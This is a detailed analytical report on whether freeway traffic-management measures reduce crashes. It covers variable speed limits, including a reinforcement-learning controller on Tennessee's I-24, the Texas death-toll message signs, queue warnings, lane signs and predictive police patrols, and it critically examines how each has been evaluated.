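The I-77 evaluation was inconclusive, as would be expected even if the signs reduced crashes. The signs, active since October 2016, show a limit below 65 mph about 5% of the time. An earlier study of this road found that about 11% of crashes happened in low visibility, so preventing three-quarters of those would reduce total crashes by only about 8%. The evaluation covered 94 crashes after activation, and chance alone can move a count that small by about 20% either way.

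Gonzales and Fontaine found only two fog-related crashes in about the first year. Average speed in fog and the variation in speed both fell. But drivers slowed mainly once they were in the fog, and much less on the approach, where the signs were meant to prepare them.

#### How agencies use the numbers

FHWA promotes variable speed limits as a proven safety measure, and its *Variable Speed Limits* says they can reduce freeway crashes by "up to" 34%. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Variable Speed Limits* (2026) still gives reductions of 34% for Wyoming and 29% for Georgia. An agency that used either figure in a business case would be relying on a single road with an unusual history.

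### Orlando and Oregon

In Abdel-Aty's simulations, variable speed limits lowered crash risk on Orlando's I-4. *Variable Speed Limit (VSL)* (Elefteriadou, Washburn and colleagues, 2012) reports that the limits installed on ten miles of the road brought no improvement in rear-end crashes. As mentioned earlier, most drivers in that study exceeded the limit by more when the signs lowered it.

Drivers can slow down in response to a lower limit and still exceed it by more than they exceeded the old one. If the limit drops from 50 to 40 mph and drivers slow from 55 to 50, for example, they go from 5 mph over the limit to 10 mph over. Drivers in Virginia responded in a similar way. However, Cho and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of I-4 that found speeds followed traffic density more closely than the posted limit, so the signs there probably had little effect.

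Elefteriadou and colleagues also held three focus groups with 24 people, who said they would not usually slow down unless the vehicles around them did. Drivers also had reason to doubt the signs. When 15 people drove the road in an instrumented car, the posted limit was often higher than the speed of traffic, and in some places it was reduced while traffic flowed freely. One detector seemed to report too little traffic.

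There was little room to vary the limit, because the minimum was 40 mph and the normal limits were 50 and 55 mph (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2009).

Oregon chose advisory signs for Highway 217, a seven-mile freeway near Portland, at the request of the state police. The state expected 20% fewer rear-end crashes. Chambers compared the three years before the signs began operating in July 2014 with up to two years afterward, using emergency calls, control-room logs and official crash records. A simple before-and-after comparison, adjusted for traffic, showed 3% to 10% more crashes, depending on the data source.

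A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because agencies tend to treat roads that have just had bad years, and crashes often fall back towards normal whether or not the treatment works. Chambers therefore also used the empirical Bayes method, which combines a road's own crash count with the number expected on similar roads. For example, if similar roads have 60 crashes a year and this one had 90, the method might estimate its true level as 80. A fall to 80 would then count as no improvement. Using this method, Chambers estimated increases in crashes of up to about 20% on Highway 217.

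Severe crashes may have fallen, but there were too few to be sure. Analysis of emergency calls, the largest of the three datasets, could reliably detect only changes of about 8% or more. The control room's new equipment may also have helped staff notice crashes they would have missed before, which would inflate the later counts. The state switched on curve warnings and travel-time signs on the same day as the speed signs, so no method could isolate the effect of the speed signs.

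FHWA's review cites two Portland-area studies with different results. One, of advisory signs, estimated 15% fewer crashes, and the other, of Highway 217, found a 12% higher crash rate.

Missouri's transport department (MoDOT) installed variable speed limits on I-270 and I-255 around St. Louis in 2008. FHWA's review gives a crash modification factor of 0.92, or 8% fewer crashes, but drivers and police were widely dissatisfied, partly because so many people ignored the limits. The state made the limits advisory in 2011 and removed the system in 2013.

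### What a risk-triggered system can borrow

The crash modification factors above describe whole systems over all hours. The decision rule needs the share of crashes prevented *while the limit is lowered*. For a system that lowers the limit only when a model raises an alarm, the two are related:

overall reduction = recall × share prevented during alarms

The commercial model that Florida tested on I-95 flagged 25% of the time windows in which crashes occurred. If lower limits prevented 15% of the crashes in those windows, total crashes would fall by about 4%. Preventing all of them would cut the total by 25%, still less than the 34% reduction that FHWA reports for Wyoming. An agency therefore cannot apply Wyoming's figure to a system that lowers limits only when predicted risk is high.

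The same limit applies to systems that respond to measured traffic. FHWA's review describes a study of I-94 in Minneapolis, where rear-end crashes did not fall significantly. Drivers had seen a reduced advisory speed before only 32% of the incidents.

Virginia could help fill this gap because it keeps an archive of the limits its signs displayed. Researchers could count the crashes that happened under lowered limits and compare them with crashes in similar traffic before activation. Cho and colleagues did not publish this count. They also did not separate the predictive mode from the reactive one, so their results can't show whether lowering the limit before traffic slows works better than lowering it afterwards.

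The speed results are easier to apply elsewhere. They suggest that American drivers, without cameras or extra police, slow by perhaps 5 mph when the limit drops, rather than the 10 mph assumed in the earlier example. In that example, slowing from 60 to 55 mph instead of 50 would cut the cost of delay from $5,700 to about $2,600. If it also halved the share of crashes prevented, to 7.5%, the alarm threshold would fall only from 21% to 19%, though the lower limit would prevent half as many crashes.

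Drivers on Virginia's I-95 often had a visible reason to slow down, as did drivers in the fog on I-77. But a crash-risk score may be high while traffic is moving normally on a dry road. Drivers who see no queue or fog, and who don't see the cars around them slowing, may behave more like those in Orlando. Some would obey the lower limit and others wouldn't, which could increase the spread of speeds, one of the strongest predictors in the crash models.

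No evaluation described here tested this, but an agency could run a simple test before waiting years for crash counts. It could run the risk model for a few months with the signs off and record when the model would have lowered the limit. It could then compare speeds at those moments with speeds when the limit was actually lowered, as Cho and colleagues did. If drivers don't slow down, or if their speeds vary more, the signs are unlikely to prevent crashes, however accurate the predictions are.

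## Letting an algorithm set the signs

Before drivers can respond to a lower limit, somebody or something has to decide to post it. An agency can hand that decision to software in four steps:

- The software shows a score on a screen, and an operator decides what to do. Ohio's prototype and central Florida's secondary-crash warnings work this way.
- The software recommends a specific response, such as lowering three signs to 50 mph, and nothing happens until an operator approves it.
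- The software acts by itself, but an operator can cancel the action, either during a short countdown or afterwards.
- The software acts and nobody reviews individual decisions, although staff can still change its settings or switch it off.

Whether an operator should approve each decision depends mainly on how many decisions there are and how much harm a wrong one can do. The five-minute model in the I-95 example would raise nearly 2,500 alarms a day, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Lane closures are much rarer, and a red X over the wrong lane could steer drivers towards a stopped car, so it is worth having a person check them. But an operator who has accepted 200 sensible suggestions may not check the next one carefully.

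Tennessee uses more than one of these steps on Interstate 24, a commuter highway between Nashville and Murfreesboro. Software sets the speed limits there with almost no human involvement, while changes to the traffic signals on a parallel road still need approval.

### A controller that learned in a simulator

A 17-mile stretch of I-24 has 67 overhead speed signs, about one every half mile, and carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. The state switched the signs on in June 2023, and at first the software followed fixed rules that kept the posted limit close to the speed of traffic. On 8 March 2024 the signs switched to a controller developed at Vanderbilt University, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning…*. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and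 adjusts itself to collect more reward.

Each sign has its own controller, but all of them use the same learned policy, meaning the function that turns sensor readings into a speed limit. Every 30 seconds, each controller receives five numbers:

- the speed and occupancy at its own sensor, usually just past the sign;
- the speed and occupancy at the sensor of the next sign upstream;
- the limit that the next sign downstream is about to show.

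Each sign's controller then sets a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The controllers run in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, so each has the limit that drivers will see next. None of them has data from further along the road, so a warning about a queue has to pass upstream from sign to sign.

The reward during training was a weighted sum:

reward = wₐ × adaptability + wₛ × safety + wₘ × mobility

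The adaptability term penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term favours limits that step down smoothly towards the back of a queue, and the mobility term favours high limits when traffic allows them. The controller responds to current traffic speed and density, and neither its inputs nor its reward includes crashes. If traffic flowed freely on a stretch with a high crash-risk score, the controller would normally still post 70 mph.

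*MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy for setting the signs on seven miles of simulated highway with eight signs. For an hour, heavy traffic met a busy on-ramp and formed a queue, and then the flow halved so that the queue could clear. The paper assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, but that each of them would also slow the drivers behind. It reported that, in a simulated test on 17 miles with 34 signs, the policy improved safety by 63.4% compared with no control, and mobility by 58.6% compared with an algorithm already in use on I-24.

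The state had planned to train the system on data from the road. *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025) reports that supply problems delayed the signs and sensors until June 2023, so the developers used simulation instead. Castro and Barbour also write that the system now learns from real traffic, but Zhang and colleagues describe only a policy trained in simulation and put on the road through tested software releases. An agency should know whether its controller keeps learning once in use, because it could then drift from the version the state approved.

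Each new version of the algorithm runs for about a month on live data without controlling any signs. The state then checks it against a list of required behaviours before it goes live. The team had been through this process 16 times by December 2024.

### Four rules around the learned policy

The learned policy is a neural network, and nobody can read off what it will do in every situation. The developers therefore surrounded it with fixed rules, which run in this order:

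1. The limit may drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next, as the US federal manual on traffic signs requires. The software removes any option that would break this rule before the policy picks. If the next sign will show 30, this one can show only 30 or 40.
2. Limits should stay close to the actual speed of traffic, so that the control room can explain them to drivers. The software corrects a choice of 30 mph, or of 70 mph in dense traffic, by rounding the measured speed up to the next multiple of ten. If the policy picks 30 while traffic is moving at 52 mph, the sign shows 60, or 50 if the next sign shows 40.
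3. No sign may exceed the legal maximum for its stretch, which is 55 or 65 mph in some places. Operators can also set a lower maximum, for example during roadworks.
4. No single sign may show a higher limit than both its neighbours. If drivers would meet 30, 60 and 50 in that order, the software changes the 60 to 50.

The fourth rule appears in two versions. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the lower of the two neighbouring limits, which would turn the 60 into a 30. The 2025 paper uses the higher. Both versions remove the bump, but drivers would see different limits. The team has published the code, so outsiders can check which version it contains.

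The order of the rules also matters, because a later rule can undo an earlier one. Suppose operators cap one sign at 50 mph for roadworks and leave the next sign upstream at 70. The cap is applied after the 10 mph rule, so drivers would face a drop of 20 mph. The control room's main software guards against this by checking the final limits before it posts them.

From March to September 2024, the system made about 34 million decisions. The table shows how often the signs displayed the policy's choice unchanged, excluding 12 signs with a maximum below 70 mph.

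| Direction | All hours | Peak hours |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, towards Nashville | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound | 97.6% | 86.5% |

Zhang and colleagues lead with the finding that the rules left "up to 98%" of the algorithm's choices unchanged. This average includes nights and other quiet hours, when nearly every sign shows 70 and there is little to correct. In the eastbound peak, the rules replaced about one choice in seven. Including the 12 other signs lowers the all-hours figures to 81% westbound and 87% eastbound, but most of the added corrections are trivial, such as changing 70 to 65 on an empty road.

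The percentages also count a limit as the policy's choice when the policy picked it from a shortened list, so they don't measure how often the 10 mph rule blocked the limit the policy would otherwise have picked.

### Better warnings than the old controller

Zhang and colleagues compared the two controllers on a four-mile stretch of I-24 where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the learned controller ran the signs while the rule-based one processed the same sensor data in the background. They then traced virtual cars through the recorded traffic. Whenever a car fell below 30 mph between two signs, the sign it had just passed should have shown 30.

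The learned controller gave this warning 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the rule-based one. False warnings, where the car never slowed to 40 mph or less, made up 1.6% of the learned controller's warnings and 1.7% of the rule-based controller's, so both had a precision of about 98%. This is far higher than the precision of crash predictions, because slow traffic just ahead is common and sensors can measure it.

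The researchers repeated the test using the roadside radar data that the controller relies on. By that measure, the controller gave 98.0% of the warnings it should have. The radar averages over time and across lanes, so it misses some of the slowdowns that the cameras record. A vendor that tests its software against the software's own input data can overstate its accuracy for the same reason.

The learned controller also responded faster to the 546 traffic jams the team found outside the usual rush-hour pattern in the first half of 2024. It took less than a minute on average, against just over two minutes for the rule-based one. The control room's own records of these events, where they existed, began more than nine minutes after the jam. Some staff now watch for signs that change at odd times or places, then use a camera to see what happened.

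These tests measured what the signs showed, and not whether drivers slowed down or crashed less.

### The state's decision support system

The speed-limit controller is one part of a larger decision support system, which Tennessee built with a $2.6 million federal grant and matching funds. Earlier systems of this kind took minutes to simulate several possible responses to an incident and show the operator the best one, while Tennessee's responds in seconds.

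For lane control signs, the system uses the closures that technicians enter. When a crash calls for a diversion, it recommends new timings for the traffic signals on State Route 1, the parallel road, and emails the cities that run them. The timings change only after the cities confirm. The evaluation did not cover the signal timing function because of construction delays.

Castro and Barbour write that such a system must know what the operator should do and then "get the operator to do it". The evaluators' goal was for operators to change or ignore few of the recommendations. They inferred from interviews that this goal was met, but they do not report how many were changed or ignored. Four staff members answered, and only one discussed the period after the system went live. This operator rated the recommendations five out of five and said they were routinely what he or she expected.

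Even an accurate count of accepted suggestions would be hard to interpret. Operators may accept nearly all of them because the suggestions are good or because the operators have stopped checking. An agency could tell the difference by occasionally including a wrong suggestion in training exercises and seeing who rejects it.

The report also credits the project with a 20% fall in the time to clear incidents. But clearance times had already fallen by 20% in the summer of 2023, before the decision support system went live, and the same operator thought clearance had become smoother but not necessarily faster.

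#### Did crashes fall?

Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the signs went live with the year after. Crashes at times when the signs showed a reduced limit, or would have shown one had they been live, fell by 14%, from 18.4 a month to 15.8. Crashes at other times rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5. Total crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 a month to 42.3, while traffic grew by 6.6%. The paper's abstract gives a 26% reduction, which equals the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise.

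Part of the 14% may come from how the researchers sorted the crashes. For the earlier year, they ran old sensor data through the algorithm to find when it would have lowered the limit. For the later year, they used the signs' actual logs. If the real signs reacted more slowly than the reconstruction, some crashes would move from the first group to the second without any change in safety. The learned controller also ran for only the last three and a half months of the later year, so the result is weak evidence of how well it works.

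Castro and Barbour compared each phase of the project with the same months in earlier years. Primary crashes fell most, by 18%, when the signs were on but the decision support system had not yet been introduced. They were 1% lower with the rule-based controller and 16% lower with the learned one. In the last phase, the estimated cost of crashes rose by 14% even though their number fell. The state chose not to switch anything off for comparison, because it did not want to deprive drivers of a possible benefit.

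The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) attributes a 14% reduction in crashes to the AI system, a claim that goes well beyond this evidence.

An independent study suggests a smaller benefit from the signs as a whole. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, used nearby interstates to estimate what would have happened without the speed and lane signs. There were 14% fewer rear-end crashes than expected and about 4% fewer property-damage crashes. Gu and Han did not test the algorithm separately.

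Gu and Han also estimated that the project returned $1.13 for each dollar spent, compared with the state's estimate of $4.98. Nearly half of the yearly crash savings in the state's estimate comes from a single fatal crash that it counts as prevented. Gu and Han left out fatal crashes because there were too few to judge, and they assumed a shorter equipment life and a higher discount rate.

### What a crash-risk trigger would need

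In the year after the signs went live, 63% of the crashes the Vanderbilt team counted happened while the nearest sign showed its normal limit. A controller that waits for slow traffic cannot prevent these. Gu and Han describe one such crash from a morning in January 2024, when the rule-based controller still set the limits. A driver changing lanes caused it at 5:45, before any real congestion had formed, so the signs had not lowered the limit. They lowered it afterwards, but 35 minutes later there was still a rear-end crash in the queue.

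A crash-risk score might have justified a lower limit before 5:45. The simplest way to add the score would be to let a high value set a temporary maximum speed limit, as operators already do for roadworks. The existing controller could still lower the limit further if traffic slowed, and the fixed rules would still apply. The system would have to apply this cap before the 10 mph rule to avoid the gap described above.

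The requirement that limits match traffic speeds would interfere with a risk trigger, which is most useful when it lowers the limit before traffic slows. It might post 50 mph while traffic is still moving at 68, a gap that Tennessee's control room wants to avoid. An agency has to decide beforehand how far below the traffic speed it will set the limit, and what it will tell drivers who see no reason to slow down.

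#### Step size and neighbouring signs

With signs half a mile apart, lowering the limit from 70 to 40 mph at one sign means showing 60 and 50 at the two signs before it. Drivers start slowing a mile before the stretch the model flagged. The decision rule has to include the delay over that mile, which raises the alarm threshold.

Models usually score each segment separately, so they may flag the first and third of three neighbouring segments. If the limit for both is 50 mph, drivers would see 50, 60 and 50 under the 10 mph rule alone. The fourth rule would change the middle sign to 50, so drivers would slow for three segments instead of two. But the rule changes only single signs, so with two unflagged segments in between, drivers could still see 50, 70, 60 and 50 within a mile and a half.

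Limits can also swing back and forth over time. Castro and Barbour warn that diversion software can send drivers to a quieter road until it fills up, then send them back. This problem was so bad in an earlier project on the Long Island Expressway in New York that engineers had to fix it before they could evaluate the system. With a risk trigger, a lower limit could calm traffic and reduce the risk score, which would raise the limit again and bring back the danger. The separate on and off thresholds and the minimum display time described earlier would help.

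#### When sensors fail

The I-24 software fills gaps in the data by interpolation. This works for a missing reading or two, but not for a radar unit that has been out of service all afternoon. On I-95 in Virginia, some faults left an old speed limit on display, which is a reason to write a fallback for such faults into the software.

If the risk model's inputs are missing or too old, the trigger should withdraw its cap and leave the signs to the ordinary controller, which needs only speed and occupancy from nearby sensors. If those sensors fail too, the software should alert an operator and return the signs to the normal limit in steps, so that a queue warning doesn't disappear all at once while the queue may still be there.

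The risk model will probably need this fallback more often than the speed controller, because it uses more kinds of data. Drawing on experience from I-24, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) advises agencies to get sensors and data feeds working reliably before they develop a model.

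#### Logs

For every decision, the log should record the sensor readings, the risk score, the limit the model calculated, any rule that changed it, the limit the sign displayed and anything an operator did. Tennessee's logs let researchers check whether the nearest sign had lowered the limit at the time of each crash, and compare two controllers in the same traffic. If crash risk triggered the signs, such logs would also provide the data for the signs-off trial suggested earlier.

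Independent evaluators also need access to the logs. Gu and Han found that consultants and contractors held much of the I-24 operating data, which made the data hard for evaluators to get. An agency can prevent this by writing evaluators' access into its contracts.

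## Warning messages, queue warnings and lane signs

Besides speed limits, a control room can use electronic signs to display a general caution such as "High crash area", a queue warning such as "Stopped traffic 1 mile", or a red X over a closed lane. A general caution identifies a risk, but drivers must work out how to respond. A queue warning describes traffic they will soon see, and a red X is an instruction not to use the lane.

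A crash-risk score alone can justify only a general caution message. To warn of a queue, the control room has to know where the queue ends, and to close a lane, it has to know which lane is blocked. The vaguest message is therefore the easiest to produce from a prediction, but the best evidence on vague messages is discouraging.

### The Texas death tolls

In August 2012, the Texas transport department began using its signs to show how many people had died on the state's roads so far that year, in messages such as "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads". By 2020, at least 27 states had done something similar.

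The effect of death-toll messages is hard to measure because agencies mostly show them when a sign has nothing more urgent to display, and those hours tend to be safer anyway. But Texas showed them for only one week a month, the week before a meeting of the state's transportation commission. The meeting dates have little to do with how dangerous the roads are, so the schedule works as a natural experiment.

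Hall and Madsen (2020), in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, studied the roads beyond 886 signs up to the end of 2017. They compared crashes on each stretch in campaign weeks with those on the same stretch in other weeks of the month. For example, they compared the crashes between 2 and 3 p.m. on Thursday 18 July 2013, in a campaign week, with those in the same hour on the other three Thursdays that month. They then subtracted any difference between the same weeks in the two and a half years before the campaign.

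The *Science* version, *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (2022), reports 1.52% more crashes in campaign weeks over the 5 km after a sign and 1.35% more over 10 km. Because the signs often showed other messages, they displayed the death toll only about 30 percentage points more of the time in those weeks than in others. Dividing 1.35% by 0.30 gives the effect of actually displaying the message, 4.5% more crashes. Hall and Madsen compare this to the effect of raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 mph.

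They propose that an alarming number takes up attention that drivers need for the road. Several of their results fit this:

- The rise in crashes grew with the number on the sign. The estimated effect dropped by 11 percentage points between January, when the signs showed the whole previous year's toll, and February, when the count started again.
- The harm was greater on busy and complicated stretches of road.
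- Crashes between vehicles rose by 1.6%, while single-vehicle crashes did not clearly change. Distracted drivers may drift out of their lane more often than they leave the road.
- Alerts about missing people, which also fill a sign with text, had no clear effect.

The cause of the rise is less certain than the rise itself. Hall and Madsen had no data on speeds, so they could not rule out that some drivers slowed down after reading the message and others didn't. In *How safe are safety messages?*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Ullman and Chrysler (2022) accept that the crash data show an effect but suggest that drivers may keep trying to work out what they are supposed to do with the number. If so, other statistics, such as the number of speeding tickets, could be just as harmful. They also point out that distraction should increase rear-end crashes in particular, which Hall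 and Madsen did not test.

The working paper's 5.9% rise in crashes on the Sunday before the campaign week officially started also deserves more suspicion than Hall and Madsen give it. The sign logs show the message on only 7% to 8% of signs that day, so each display would have had to increase crashes by about three-quarters to cause the rise. Hall and Madsen think their logs, which mostly come from later years, understate how often staff switched the message on early. That may be part of the explanation, but chance probably contributed too, and the main estimate is itself small.

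### Virginia, Michigan and Iowa

No other state has repeated the Texas experiment. Madsen told The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, that he and Hall had written to all 28 states that post death tolls, proposing further research, and had not heard back.

*Messaging and Driving* (Cardazzi, 2021) is the closest study to a replication and covers 352 signs in Virginia from 2017 to 2020. Virginia schedules its safety slogans months ahead, often around holidays or film releases, so their timing is also unrelated to traffic. The study found no significant difference in crashes between safety slogans and ordinary messages. But nearly all the estimates were of more crashes with slogans, and they shrank with distance from the sign, as in Texas. Virginia's slogans, such as "Click it or ticket", are less alarming than a death toll.

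Cardazzi found a clearer effect for format. There were more crashes in the 3 to 5 km after signs that alternated between two or more pages of text than after signs with one page, and traffic near the multi-page signs was 2% to 4% slower. Cardazzi estimates that the extra pages caused 1,875 more crashes in a year, about 1.5% of the state's total. Operators might use more pages when conditions are already worse, which would produce the same pattern. Cardazzi therefore used the message on display at the start of each hour, before any crash in that hour could change it, and checked that incidents a sign was unlikely to cause, such as debris on the road, did not also rise.

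*Effectiveness of Crash Fact/Safety Message Signs on Dynamic Message Signs* (Savolainen, Gates and colleagues, 2021) compared 202 signs in Michigan over five years. Crashes downstream of a sign neither rose nor fell with the number of days it showed safety messages. The study could not have detected an effect as small as the one in Texas, though its result is often taken as reassurance. Its rounded standard error implies that a sign showing safety messages every day could have had anything from about a fifth fewer crashes to a fifth more than a sign that never showed them. The study also used yearly crash counts, which included days without a message.

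Iowa's transport department, which posts a death toll every Friday, dismissed the Texas result as "a single study that focuses on one location", according to KRNA's *Iowa's "Roadside Chats" May Do More Harm Than Good*. The department added that it had never heard of its messages contributing to a crash. This is not evidence either way, because a 1.35% rise on a road with 300 crashes a year is about four more crashes, and few drivers would blame a sign for them.

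Ullman and Chrysler note that FHWA discouraged displaying death tolls and other statistics on these signs in 2021, before the *Science* article came out.

### From death tolls to crash-risk messages

A crash-risk message is probably less harmful than a death-toll message because it need not include a number or mention death, it refers to the road the driver is on, and it appears only when the risk is raised.

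But it has the same weakness. Hall and Madsen distinguish generic warnings, such as "driving is dangerous", from specific ones, such as "sharp turn ahead", and "High crash area" is closer to the generic kind. Wang and colleagues proposed "Reduce Your Speed" for Florida, and the Las Vegas pilot described in the next section used "Reduce Speed". Both messages at least give drivers an instruction, but no reason for it.

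The commercial model that Florida tested raised nearly all its alarms on a crowded urban freeway in the afternoon. The Texas death-toll messages also did the most harm on busy, complicated roads, while they seemed to reduce crashes on the simplest ones. A warning may therefore work better on a quiet rural highway than on I-95 in Miami's suburbs.

If a message does distract drivers, a better prediction increases the harm, because it puts the message where more crashes would happen anyway. In the Florida test, a crash followed 17.5% of the afternoon alarms. At the average cost of $180,000 per crash used earlier, a message that prevents 1% of crashes saves about $315 each time it appears. One that raises crashes by 4.5%, as in Texas, costs about $1,400. Nobody has measured which effect is closer to that of a crash-risk message, so an agency should not assume that a cheap message is harmless.

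Specific messages have a better record, although most of the evidence is about speed. Savolainen and colleagues describe a Montana study in which drivers slowed for warnings about animals on the road, especially in the dark. Cardazzi cites research in which congestion messages slowed drivers only when the congestion was nearby. In Michigan's field tests, anti-speeding messages had almost no effect on speed. A "move over" message got more drivers to keep to the speed limit as they passed a vehicle on the shoulder, but a parked police car had more influence than any message.

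### Queue warnings

Queue warnings are designed to be specific. According to FHWA, software detects the queue and selects the message, but an operator may have to approve it before it is displayed.

A queue warning can become out of date while it awaits approval. If the back of a queue moves upstream at 10 mph, it covers a mile in six minutes, so stopped traffic could reach a sign that still reads "Stopped traffic 1 mile." Tennessee's control-room records lagged behind unusual traffic jams by nine minutes, long enough for a queue to grow by a mile and a half at that speed.

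Minnesota tested automatic queue warnings on two Minneapolis-area freeways. According to MnDOT's *ATM Queue Warning Systems Can Reduce Freeway Crashes* (2017), one site had far fewer crashes and near-crashes, and speeds became more even at the other. Brian Kary, a freeway engineer at MnDOT, said the main lesson was that fast, accurate detection wins drivers' trust.

The size of the benefit is less clear. U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) reports that crashes fell by 56% and near-crashes by 69% in Minnesota. An earlier account of the trial reports falls of 22% and 54% for the first three months. The results may differ because of the period or the method, and an agency should find out which before it uses the 56% figure in a business case. For work zones in Texas, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Queue Warning* cites a small study that estimated an 18% to 45% reduction in crash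 potential.

#### Florida's Turnpike

*Northern & Southern Queue Warning System Installation Project* (Florida's Turnpike Enterprise, 2023) describes a $5.5 million installation of automated queue warnings on six toll roads from Miami to Orlando and Tampa, due for completion in mid-2024. The project concentrates on interchanges where traffic backs up onto the main road. When radar detects slow or stopped traffic there, it triggers a message on the signs upstream.

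America's Transportation Awards' *Florida Department of Transportation's Systemwide Queue Warning Implementation Project* reports that the system also uses cameras and speed data bought from outside companies. It sends warnings to the signs and the state's traffic information service without control room staff having to act.

The same award entry gives the first-year fall in rear-end crashes for three regions:

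- 22.3% in Central Florida
- 14.8% along the Treasure Coast
- 11.1% in West Central Florida

These numbers are plausible for a queue warning, but the entry gives no measurement method, crash counts, traffic volumes or comparison roads. It also gives no definition of how close to a sign a crash had to be to count. The Turnpike does not appear to have published an evaluation with these details.

How much these percentages mean depends on the crash counts behind them. If rear-end crashes in a region fell from 100 to 85, chance alone would produce a drop that large about one year in seven, but it would almost never produce a fall from 1,000 to 852. The entry also has no figure for Miami-Dade or Broward, two of the busiest counties on the Turnpike's installation list. Some of the fall may be the return to normal that often follows a bad year, though a plain before-and-after count can also hide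 a benefit, as it probably did on I-95 in Virginia. Florida still needs a proper study, and the percentages are a good reason to do one.

Pennsylvania's queue protection system uses speeds from vehicles on the road, so an agency that already owns message signs can copy it without putting a radar unit at every bottleneck. America's Transportation Awards' *Pennsylvania Department of Transportation's Automatic Queue Protection System* lists 18 installations, most from late 2022 and 2023.

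### Lane signs in Central Florida

There is much less evidence for lane control signs, which agencies usually install with other measures. On two toll roads around Orlando, State Routes 417 and 429, the Central Florida Expressway Authority combines them with variable speed limits and a shoulder that it can open as an extra lane. Operators monitor cameras and automatic incident alerts. Once they confirm an incident, the signs close the affected lane and the speed limit drops from 70 mph to 60 and then 55 over the three gantries upstream, which are about half a mile apart.

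*Safety Performance Evaluation of Integrated Active Traffic Management on Freeways* (Tahmid, 2026) compared 135 segments of these roads with 100 segments without the system, from October 2024 to March 2026. The study matched the two groups on layout, number of lanes, speed limit and traffic. The table shows the unadjusted difference in crashes per mile travelled, and the crash modification factor after adjusting for traffic, layout and shoulder width.

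| Crash type | Difference in crash rate | Adjusted factor |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −32.8% | 0.596 |
| Rear-end | −29.5% | 0.609 |
| Sideswipe | −26.7% | 0.679 |
| Injury | −48.4% | 0.463 |
| Off-road | −57.6% | none given |

The adjusted reduction was 54% where vehicles merge, exit or cross paths and 27% on plain stretches. Tahmid considers the difference natural because lane signs and lower limits should help most where drivers change lanes.

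A 40% reduction in all crashes is hard to attribute to signs that change only for incidents and congestion. In Tennessee, only 37% of crashes happened while the nearest sign showed a reduced speed limit, so preventing all of those crashes would not have produced a 40% reduction.

The gap between the two groups is widest for off-road crashes, yet a red X or a lower speed limit at a queue should do little to keep a driver from running off an open road. This gap too is more likely due to differences between the roads, for instance in their pavement, shoulders or drivers. Tahmid had no crash data from before the system opened, so could not tell whether the segments with the system were already safer.

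The adjusted factor of 0.596 also leaves out the segments where the system begins or ends, which may be dangerous. Only treated roads have such segments, and the model gives them a separate term. Expected crashes there are about 4.3 times those on otherwise similar treated segments. Combining the two terms gives about 2.6 times as many crashes as on a similar segment without the system. This may be because the ends coincide with awkward interchanges, but drivers there also have to adjust to new limits or lose a lane. An agency that used 0.596 to estimate the benefit of a short installation, where the ends make up more of the length, could be badly wrong.

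### What a prediction can add

A crash-risk score might help a queue warning triggered by measured speeds appear sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brief dip in speed at one detector turns into a queue 20% of the time on an ordinary day and 50% of the time when the score is high. An agency that wants at least half its warnings to be right would wait another minute for confirmation on the ordinary day, but post the warning at once when the score is high. In both cases the sign would report a slowdown that sensors had measured. A queue growing at 10 mph lengthens by 880 feet in that minute, more than the 720 feet a driver needs to slow from 70 mph to 10.

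A crash-risk score is almost useless for setting lane signs, because crash models rate a whole stretch of road rather than individual lanes. Closing a lane because of a high score would also put the same traffic into fewer lanes, and dense traffic is one of the things that raises the score.

Prediction is most useful for crashes that happen before any queue forms. For these crashes, the message should be based on the main factors behind the risk score. If the main factor is ice, the sign can warn of ice. If the main factors are the hour and the road's crash history, there is no specific hazard to warn drivers about, and the agency would do better to keep the sign free and respond another way.

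Operators don't need a risk score to post a warning about reported ice. But they may sometimes have roadworks, rain, a stalled car and a travel time to show on one sign, and Cardazzi's results suggest that cycling through them on several pages is a poor solution. A score that ranked the hazards by the crashes they were likely to cause could help the software choose which one to show.

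## Sending police and patrols to predicted locations

Drivers slow down when they see a police car at the roadside, regardless of why it is there, so patrols are a natural response to a high risk score when no specific hazard has been identified. Two American pilot projects come closest to testing this idea. Police in Las Vegas acted on the forecasts, but the published crash counts cover only 29 days of the live test. Nobody acted on the forecasts in St. Louis, though evaluators checked them for two years.

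### The Las Vegas pilot

In Las Vegas, WayCare, the company whose model Florida later tested, worked with the Regional Transportation Commission of Southern Nevada, the Nevada Highway Patrol and the state's transport department. Wang and colleagues, who interviewed the company for Florida, give the fullest account. The pilot ran from September 2017 to September 2018 on 5.4 miles of Interstate 15, with four to seven lanes each way and six interchanges. Most of that year was spent collecting data and adapting the software, which ran live only in August and September 2018.

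WayCare took most of its traffic data, including speeds, braking and acceleration, from crowdsourced apps such as Waze. It also used data on roadworks, weather, concerts and sports events. When the predicted risk on a stretch of road passed 83%, a warning appeared in the control room, up to two hours before the expected crash. A police car then parked there with its lights flashing, and signs upstream showed "Reduce Speed" or "Police Monitoring Ahead". According to Insurance Journal, the transport department made sure the officers had safety barriers.

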